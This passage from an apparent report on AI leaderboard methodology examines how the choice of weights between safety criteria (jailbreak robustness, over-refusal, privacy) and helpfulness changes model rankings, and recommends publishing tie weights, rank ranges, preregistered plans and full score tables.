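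$$\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

The table shows this for three pairs of aiXamine models whose combined scores are close at equal weights. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the exact share of the weight space in which the first model stays ahead.

| Pair | Average lead | $\sigma_d$ | Standard deviation of combined lead | Share of weights that keep the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
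| Gemma4-31B over Gemma4-26B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 98% |
| GPT-5 over Gemini 3 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 67% |
| GPT-4o over Qwen3.5-27B | 1.7 | 22.6 | 7.1 | 62% |

The two Gemma models have similar strengths, so none of the six profiles reverses their order, even though the gap between them is small. GPT-4o's lead over Qwen3.5-27B is the largest of the three but also the most sensitive to the weights, because GPT-4o is 42.7 points ahead on privacy and 48.1 points behind on jailbreak robustness.

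Conflicting criteria produce many pairs like the last one. If two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs in which one model is better on both is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Jailbreak robustness and over-refusal have a correlation of −0.39 across all the aiXamine models. One model is better on both criteria in 37% of pairs, so changing the weights on these two criteria could reverse the order of the other 63%. At a correlation of 0.96, like that between BBH and MMLU-Pro, one model is better on both in 91% of pairs.

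Conflict between criteria also limits how closely a combined score can track both. Sha and Zhao prove that if two criteria have correlation $\rho$, no sum with positive weights can have a correlation above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with both. Equal weights on standardised scores reach this limit. Each criterion then has a covariance of $1+\rho$ with the sum, and dividing by the sum's standard deviation, $\sqrt{2+2\rho}$, gives the limit. For jailbreak robustness and over-refusal the limit is 0.55, so any positively weighted sum of the two has a correlation of at most 0.55 with at least one of them.

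The conflict tends to be worse among the top-ranked models, which buyers care about most. A model with a weak score on one criterion reaches the top of a leaderboard only if it makes up for it on others, so selecting the best totals creates negative correlations or strengthens existing ones. Among the top 15 aiXamine models, the correlation between jailbreak robustness and over-refusal is −0.51, compared with −0.39 among all the models. Deniz and colleagues found that privacy's correlations with the other criteria averaged only 0.13 in absolute value across all the models, but in the top 15 its correlation with jailbreak robustness is −0.69.

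Sha and Zhao found that the correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, have a correlation of about 0.5 across the full leaderboard but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. A correlation from a whole leaderboard can therefore make the ranking of a shortlist look more stable than it is.

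### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Earlier work on benchmarks of all kinds found a link between disagreement among tasks and unstable rankings. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Zhang and Hardt measured how much the tasks disagree and how far the final ranking could move under changes that keep the order of models on every task the same.

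Their measure of disagreement, which they call diversity, is one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance. With $n$ tasks and $m$ models, if $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all the tasks and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums, then

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{n^2(m^3 - m)}.$$

It is 0 when all the tasks give the same order and close to 1 when the orders are unrelated.

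To measure stability for benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt imagined replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the answers on task $j$ stays correct, model $i$'s expected score changes from $s_{ij}$ to

$$\alpha_j s_{ij} + (1-\alpha_j)p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the score against random answers. The second term is the same for every model and can't affect the order. The models therefore rank by $\sum_j \alpha_j s_{ij}$, which is a weighted sum with weights proportional to $\alpha_j$. Adding noise to the answers is a way of reweighting the tasks. An optimisation program then looked for the shares that would change the ranking most, so the results describe close to the worst case and not a typical one.

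Zhang and Hardt report the share of model pairs whose order reverses and call it tau, with 0 meaning identical orders. The table converts their figures for three benchmarks to the usual Kendall's tau. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, and OpenLLM is the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, limited to its top 100 models. The last column gives the largest change in any model's rank as a share of the largest change possible.

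| Benchmark | Diversity | Tau after the worst reweighting found | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.76 | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.78 | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | −0.08 | 86% |

Diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96 across the seven benchmarks and some artificial ones. The artificial benchmarks include two extremes, a single task copied 100 times and a set of 100 random tasks, which probably make the correlation higher than it would be among real benchmarks alone.

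The program could give one task at least 100 times the weight of another, which few evaluators would defend. Zhang and Hardt also tried a narrower limit on OpenLLM, where no task could have more than twice the weight of another. The worst tau they found was then 0.74, but one model moved by 45% of the list's length.

By the same measure, the top 15 aiXamine models have a diversity of 0.90 across the nine criteria. Nine random orders would average 0.89, so the criteria's rankings of these models are no more alike than random ones. Part of this comes from selecting the models by their total scores, but the result is consistent with the large ranking changes between user profiles.

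Some of the trade-off is unavoidable, because reweighting can change the overall ranking only if the tasks rank the models differently. An evaluator could make a safety leaderboard more stable by no longer measuring over-refusal, but the leaderboard would be worse. Zhang and Hardt call their changes irrelevant because the changes preserve the order of the models on each task. That description fits noise in an answer key, but changing the relative weights of safety and helpfulness changes what the ranking is supposed to measure.

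Ranking models by how often they beat others, instead of by average score, avoids the problem of combining different units but creates another instability, because the ranking then depends on which models are included. Zhang and Hardt showed that adding weaker models to such a leaderboard can reorder the ones at the top, which can't happen with a weighted sum of fixed scores. In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found the same effect when they ranked models on accuracy, speed and length of output. In 44 of 57 exam subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others.

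They also looked for conditions under which majority voting, which ranks one model above another if it leads on more criteria, avoids both this effect and cycles. One condition is that the models can be ordered along a line so that, on every criterion, performance has a single peak and falls on both sides of it. This held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and criteria. Criteria can meet the condition even when they conflict. For example, if models are ordered from permissive to cautious, over-refusal scores could peak at the permissive end and jailbreak scores at the cautious end.

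Rankings based on win rates are more sensitive to which other models are on the list than rankings based on average scores, but they are harder to game by training on the test. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the ranking used average scores and 22 when it used win rates.

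## Reporting how much of the ranking the evaluator's choices settle

Evaluators often summarize a weight test in one figure, such as a mean tau of 0.775 or an order that held in 94% of trials. A buyer choosing between two models can't tell from such a figure whether other reasonable weights would reverse their order. The evaluator has to publish results for individual pairs and models to show that.

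In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński call one option necessarily preferred to another if it is ahead under every value function that fits the decision maker's stated preferences, and possibly preferred if it is ahead under at least one. On a leaderboard, the weights in the plausible set correspond to these value functions. A pair of models is fixed if the same model is ahead under all the weights in the set, and open if the weights determine which is ahead. Kadziński, Greco and Słowiński (2012) added the best and worst rank that each option can reach.

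### What to publish

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The weights and who chose them | Weights are value judgements, and the person making them may have a stake in the result |
| The plausible set and the reason for it | All the items below depend on it, except dominance and the tie weights |
| Pairs fixed by dominance | Nobody can reverse these by arguing about weights |
| Pairs fixed within the plausible set | These hold for everyone who accepts the set |
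| Pairs left open | Here the evaluator's choice of weights decided the order |
| Each model's range of ranks | Several pairs can reverse together, or can be unable to |
| First-place shares and the distribution behind them | A possible leader may lead under many weights or hardly any |
| The tie weights nearest the published weights | Readers with a different weight in mind can see whether it changes anything |

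The first item is often incomplete. Deniz and colleagues, for example, say they derived their user profiles from risk priorities in guidelines such as the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Readers know who chose the weights and what they consulted, but not how they converted the guidelines into weights.

Counting open pairs doesn't give a model's range of possible ranks. Each of the other five models ranks above GPT-5 at some weight, but no weight puts more than three of them above it at once, so its worst rank is fourth, not sixth. With many criteria, randomly drawn weights can give too narrow a range, but an integer program can find the exact best and worst ranks.

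Country rankings already come with something similar. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) adds intervals to the ranks in an index that covers 139 economies and 78 indicators. The auditors, who work for the European Commission and not for the index, ran simulations that varied the weights, the estimates for missing data and the formula that combines the scores. According to a summary from WIPO (2025), the UN agency that publishes the index, every published rank lies inside its 90% interval. That is weak reassurance by itself, and readers also need to know how wide the intervals are, because a wide interval contains the published rank more easily than a narrow one.

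### The six models

Suppose an evaluator publishes the six-model ranking with a safety weight of 0.5 and accepts any safety weight from 0.35 to 0.65, a range invented for this example. Within that range, a point on either criterion is worth at most about 1.9 points on the other.

| Model | Rank at 0.5 | Ranks, all weights | Ranks, 0.35 to 0.65 | First-place share, all weights | First-place share, 0.35 to 0.65 |
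|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 1 | 1–5 | 1–2 | 33% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2 | 1–6 | 2–3 | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 16% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 | 4 | 1–5 | 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3–5 | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 2–6 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The shares assume that every weight in the range is equally likely. Gemini 3 dominates GPT-4o, so it ranks higher at every weight. The other 14 of the 15 pairs can reverse if any weight is allowed, but 12 of them keep the same order throughout the narrower range. The two exceptions are GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, which tie at a weight of 0.403, and GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, which tie at 0.472. Starting from a weight of 0.5, the ranking first changes at 0.472 in one direction and at 0.678 in the other, where Grok 4 passes Gemini 3. The leader first changes at 0.403 and 0.730, respectively.

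A leaderboard could print this under its table:

> Only two pairs of models change order as the safety weight varies from 0.35 to 0.65. GPT-5 ranks first below a weight of 0.403, and Claude-4.5 ranks first above it. The other pair is GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B.

The sentence names its range because the claim would be false without it. Other ranges centred on 0.5 give quite different results from the same scores:

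| Safety weight | Open pairs | Possible leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1 | Claude-4.5 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 2 | GPT-5, Claude-4.5 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 2 | GPT-5, Claude-4.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 6 | GPT-5, Claude-4.5, Qwen3.5-27B |
| 0.20 to 0.80 | 11 | Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5, Qwen3.5-27B |
| 0 to 1 | 14 | Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5, Qwen3.5-27B |

The evaluator can also report how far the limits of the range could move before the claim failed. The same two pairs stay open, and no others, as long as the lower limit is between 0.336 and 0.403 and the upper limit is between 0.472 and 0.678. Reducing the lower limit from 0.35 to 0.33 would open a third pair. The claim about first place holds over a wider range, since the lower limit could fall to 0.246 and the upper limit could rise to 0.730 before a third model could lead.

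"Fixed" here means fixed for the published scores. At a safety weight of 0.65, Claude-4.5 leads Qwen3.5-27B by only 0.3 points. With the one-point errors assumed earlier, the probability that Claude-4.5 is really ahead at that weight is about 0.61, so the evaluator should mark this pair as fixed by the weights but unresolved by the tests. Even dominance can depend on measurement error. Gemini 3 dominates GPT-4o because it leads by 0.04 points on over-refusal. If GPT-4o were really one point better on that criterion, Gemini 3 would no longer dominate it, but GPT-4o would rank higher only at safety weights below 0.05.

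### A benchmark that lists what survives

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, from July 2026, comes close to this kind of reporting. The benchmark asks a model the same question in different ways, for example what experts believe and what the model itself believes, and gives higher scores to models whose answers change accordingly. The combined score is

$$(0.20A + 0.50D + 0.30P)(1 + 0.25C).$$

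$A$ is the change in first-person wording such as "I think", $D$ is the change in how many sentences take a position, $P$ is how much the meaning of an answer changes between a neutral question and one about experts, and $C$ is how consistent the model's positions are. The paper gives a reason for each weight. It gives $D$ the most weight because $D$ is the hardest to fake, and $A$ the least because a model can add "I think" without changing anything else.

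The paper then recomputes the ranking of eight models under nine other rules and separates the conclusions that still hold from those that don't. The same four models rank at the top, and the same two at the bottom, under every rule that combines the metrics. The paper describes the order within the top three as an artefact of the weights and does not name a winner.

The paper leaves out the tie weights, but they can be calculated from the published scores. The table changes one weight at a time, rescales the others and keeps $C$ fixed, except in the last row.

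| Result | The paper's verdict | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The same four models are in the top four | Robust | One metric gets nearly 90% of the weight |
| Qwen3-Next is seventh and Gemini-3.1-Pro last | Robust | $A$ or $P$ gets about 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 is first | Not robust | $P$ gets less than about 17% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 is above Gemma-3-27B | Not robust | The 0.25 in front of $C$ falls to about 0.24 |

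These figures support the paper's verdicts and show that the disputed places depend on different choices. DeepSeek-V3.2 stays first under every combined rule the paper tried, but all of those rules gave $P$ at least 20%. The paper says that $P$ compares the wrong pair of questions and should be recomputed or reported separately. Gemma-3-27B comes first when $P$ is left out. Claude-Sonnet-4.6's lead over Gemma-3-27B comes entirely from the consistency bonus. The three weights in the first bracket can't produce that lead, because Gemma-3-27B scores at least as high on all three metrics.

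The paper is less careful about measurement error. It defends two gaps in the ranking, between third and fourth place and between sixth and seventh, on the grounds that the 95% intervals don't overlap. That is true of third and fourth, but the intervals for sixth (0.530 to 0.684) and seventh (0.418 to 0.589) do overlap. Seventh place is robust to the weights, but the data don't clearly separate it from sixth.

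### Letting users set the weights

Another way to deal with disputed weights is to let each user choose their own. Ma and colleagues' Dynaboard let users weight accuracy, speed and similar criteria. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, let users weight topics, using 135,634 votes from LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. About 30% of the prompts there were about programming and software, so developers' preferences implicitly had a large weight in the overall ranking. The ranking for data processing had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

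In the interface, users pick topics, leave out subtopics, give some topics extra weight and read the prompts while the ranking updates. Ten people with AI experience tried it in 45-minute sessions. One left out mathematics too advanced for the intended students, and another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from too few votes. Small vote counts are a general problem with custom rankings, since a narrower selection leaves fewer votes and larger errors.

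The study shows that experienced people can use such a tool sensibly, but it didn't test whether they ended up with better models. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases. The live ranking adds to that risk, because users can keep adjusting the weights until their preferred model ranks first. A tool for safety and helpfulness could have users set the weights before they see the ranking.

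It could also mark the tie weights on the slider. In the six-model example, someone looking for the best model would only need to know which of the four leaders' ranges their safety weight fell in, not its exact value.

### Shortlists for users who disagree

When users set their own weights, each gets a separate ranking. A public leaderboard still has to show some models at the top, though its visitors may want very different things. The plain-language summary of *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the example of some users who value safety and caution and others who prefer creativity.

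In the paper, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues propose that the top of a leaderboard should contain something for every large group. They use a condition from voting theory called local stability. A shortlist $W$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside it,

$$\Pr(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

A ranking is locally stable if this holds for the top model, the top two models and so on. In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The usual method for turning votes into scores puts a, b and c on top. These are the three worst models for 40% of users, which is more than the allowed third. Replacing one of the three with f solves the problem.

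However, the votes alone can't reveal this. Haghtalab and colleagues give a second population in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, yet the results for every pair of models are exactly the same. A leaderboard needs several votes from the same person to distinguish the two populations.

Local stability can be impossible to achieve with any weighted sum. In the earlier crowd, 45% had a safety weight of 0.1 and preferred Gemini 3, while 55% had a weight of 0.9 and preferred Qwen3.5-27B. Each group is larger than a third of the crowd, so a locally stable top three must contain both models. No single safety weight puts both in the top three, so any top three based on one weight leaves out the favourite of at least 45% of the crowd.

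Haghtalab and colleagues tested two algorithms on simulated users whose preferences clustered around 20 LMArena prompt categories. The usual ranking violated local stability for the top four or five models in some simulations, whereas both algorithms satisfied it in every simulation. These experiments are better evidence than the theory, because the proven guarantee is about 16 times looser than the condition. It allows up to $16/k$ of users to prefer a model excluded from a shortlist of $k$, which is no limit at all when $k$ is 16 or less. The algorithms also have to choose which models each person compares, so they can't use votes that a site has already collected.

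Local stability also counts only what users prefer and ignores harm to anyone else. If 40% of users wanted a model that would help with anything, a locally stable top three would have to include one they liked. A leaderboard could first set a minimum safety score, then apply local stability to the models that pass. A school that must buy one model for everybody can't use a shortlist that pleases each group separately. In this crowd, the school might do better with GPT-5, which both groups rank third.

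### Objections to reporting ranges

A leaderboard can still publish the single ranking that buyers need. The OECD describes composite indexes as much easier to interpret than many separate indicators, but also says that users often misread them because they can't see how the numbers were produced. Publishing the ranges alongside the ranking addresses that problem and keeps the ranking easy to interpret.

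Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, would go further and report capability, behaviour under attack and openness about safety as separate layers. For example, in their table of ten models, Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest average over six safety and disclosure measures, but Llama 4 scores better against an attacker who gets 100 attempts (0.52 to 0.37), which matters to a buyer worried about persistent attackers. But separate layers leave the buyer to combine them, so they work best alongside a combined score.

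More seriously, ranges can hide a clear result. The order of GPT-5 and Grok 4 counts as open when all weights are allowed, although Grok 4 is ahead only when the safety weight is below 0.023. Printing the weight at which the two models tie next to each open pair solves this.

Ranges of ranks also don't show how much a buyer would lose by choosing the wrong model. The evaluator can show this by reporting each model's largest gap behind the leader across the plausible set of weights. For weights between 0.35 and 0.65, the largest gap is 0.7 points for Claude-4.5, 2.1 for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.4 for GPT-5. Someone unsure of their weight within this range has a good reason to choose Claude-4.5, even though no model leads throughout it. Choosing the model with the smallest maximum gap is called minimax regret, and the result also depends on the plausible set. Over all weights, GPT-5 has the smallest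 maximum gap, at 9.3 points, compared with 12.1 for Claude-4.5.

Vendors could use adjustable weights to find a flattering ranking. Every developer of the five except xAI, the maker of Grok 4, could advertise a first place under some choice of weights. But any vendor with the score table can already run this search, so removing the adjustable weights would mainly stop readers from checking the result. A leaderboard can instead require anyone who quotes a custom rank to also quote the weights and the default rank. For example, the maker of Qwen3.5-27B could fairly say "First at a safety weight of 0.8, second at the default of 0.5."

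### Fixing the choices in advance

The evaluator can be selective as well. Someone who favoured Claude-4.5 could pick the range from 0.45 to 0.55 after seeing the scores and report that it leads throughout. A critic could pick 0.20 to 0.80 and report four possible leaders and 11 open pairs. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, but readers could not tell which other ranges they had tried.

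The usual remedy is to publish the plan before the results. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend this for studies of whether benchmark gains reflect real improvement, where researchers should register their measures, expected result and rules for excluding data before they compare models. They also want the decision at hand to justify the weights. For a leaderboard, a dated plan would cover:

- the criteria, their scales and the rule that combines them
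- the treatment of missing and unreadable answers
- the default weights, the plausible set and the reasons for both
- the distribution for any random draws
- the claims to be tested, such as who comes first or which models make the top five

The plan should specify the scale for each score, because scales can act as hidden weights. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, the scale for $P$ depends on which models take part, so adding one model can change every other model's score. The paper recommends fixing the scale for the next version. It also says that nobody tuned the formula to the leaderboard, and readers could have checked this if there had been a dated plan.

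A running leaderboard can't fully follow this advice, since its evaluator already knows the scores of the models on the list. Even a change that might look minor, such as lowering the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.4, would put GPT-5 ahead of Claude-4.5 by 0.04 points. The evaluator can reduce this problem by changing weights only in numbered editions and publishing both the old and the new ranks for the same scores. New models then enter under weights that the evaluator chose before seeing their results.

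Evaluators also shouldn't have to keep a planned metric that they have found to be faulty. They can correct it, disclose the change and report the planned result next to the corrected one. For the stance benchmark, readers would then see that DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks first with $P$ and Gemma-3-27B ranks first without it.

### Releasing the scores

No set of plausible weights will satisfy every reader, so the evaluator should also publish every model's score on every criterion. For aiXamine, that means 1,089 scores, covering 121 models on nine criteria. Deniz and colleagues print some of these in their paper and provide the full leaderboard on their website. The six-model example uses only 12 of the scores, so anyone who rejects the range from 0.35 to 0.65 can redo it in a spreadsheet.

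Scores rounded to one decimal are too coarse to order near-ties, such as Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 in the nine-criterion ranking. The leaderboard should report a standard error for each score. It should also label any estimates, as Ulurmak and Kurban do for 13 of their 70 basic values. If it has user profiles, it should give their weights as numbers.

Evaluators sometimes keep test prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. They can still release the table, because average scores don't reveal the prompts. They can also publish which numbered prompts each model passed without printing the text. Others could then resample these results to check whether a small gap between two models might be due to the choice of prompts.
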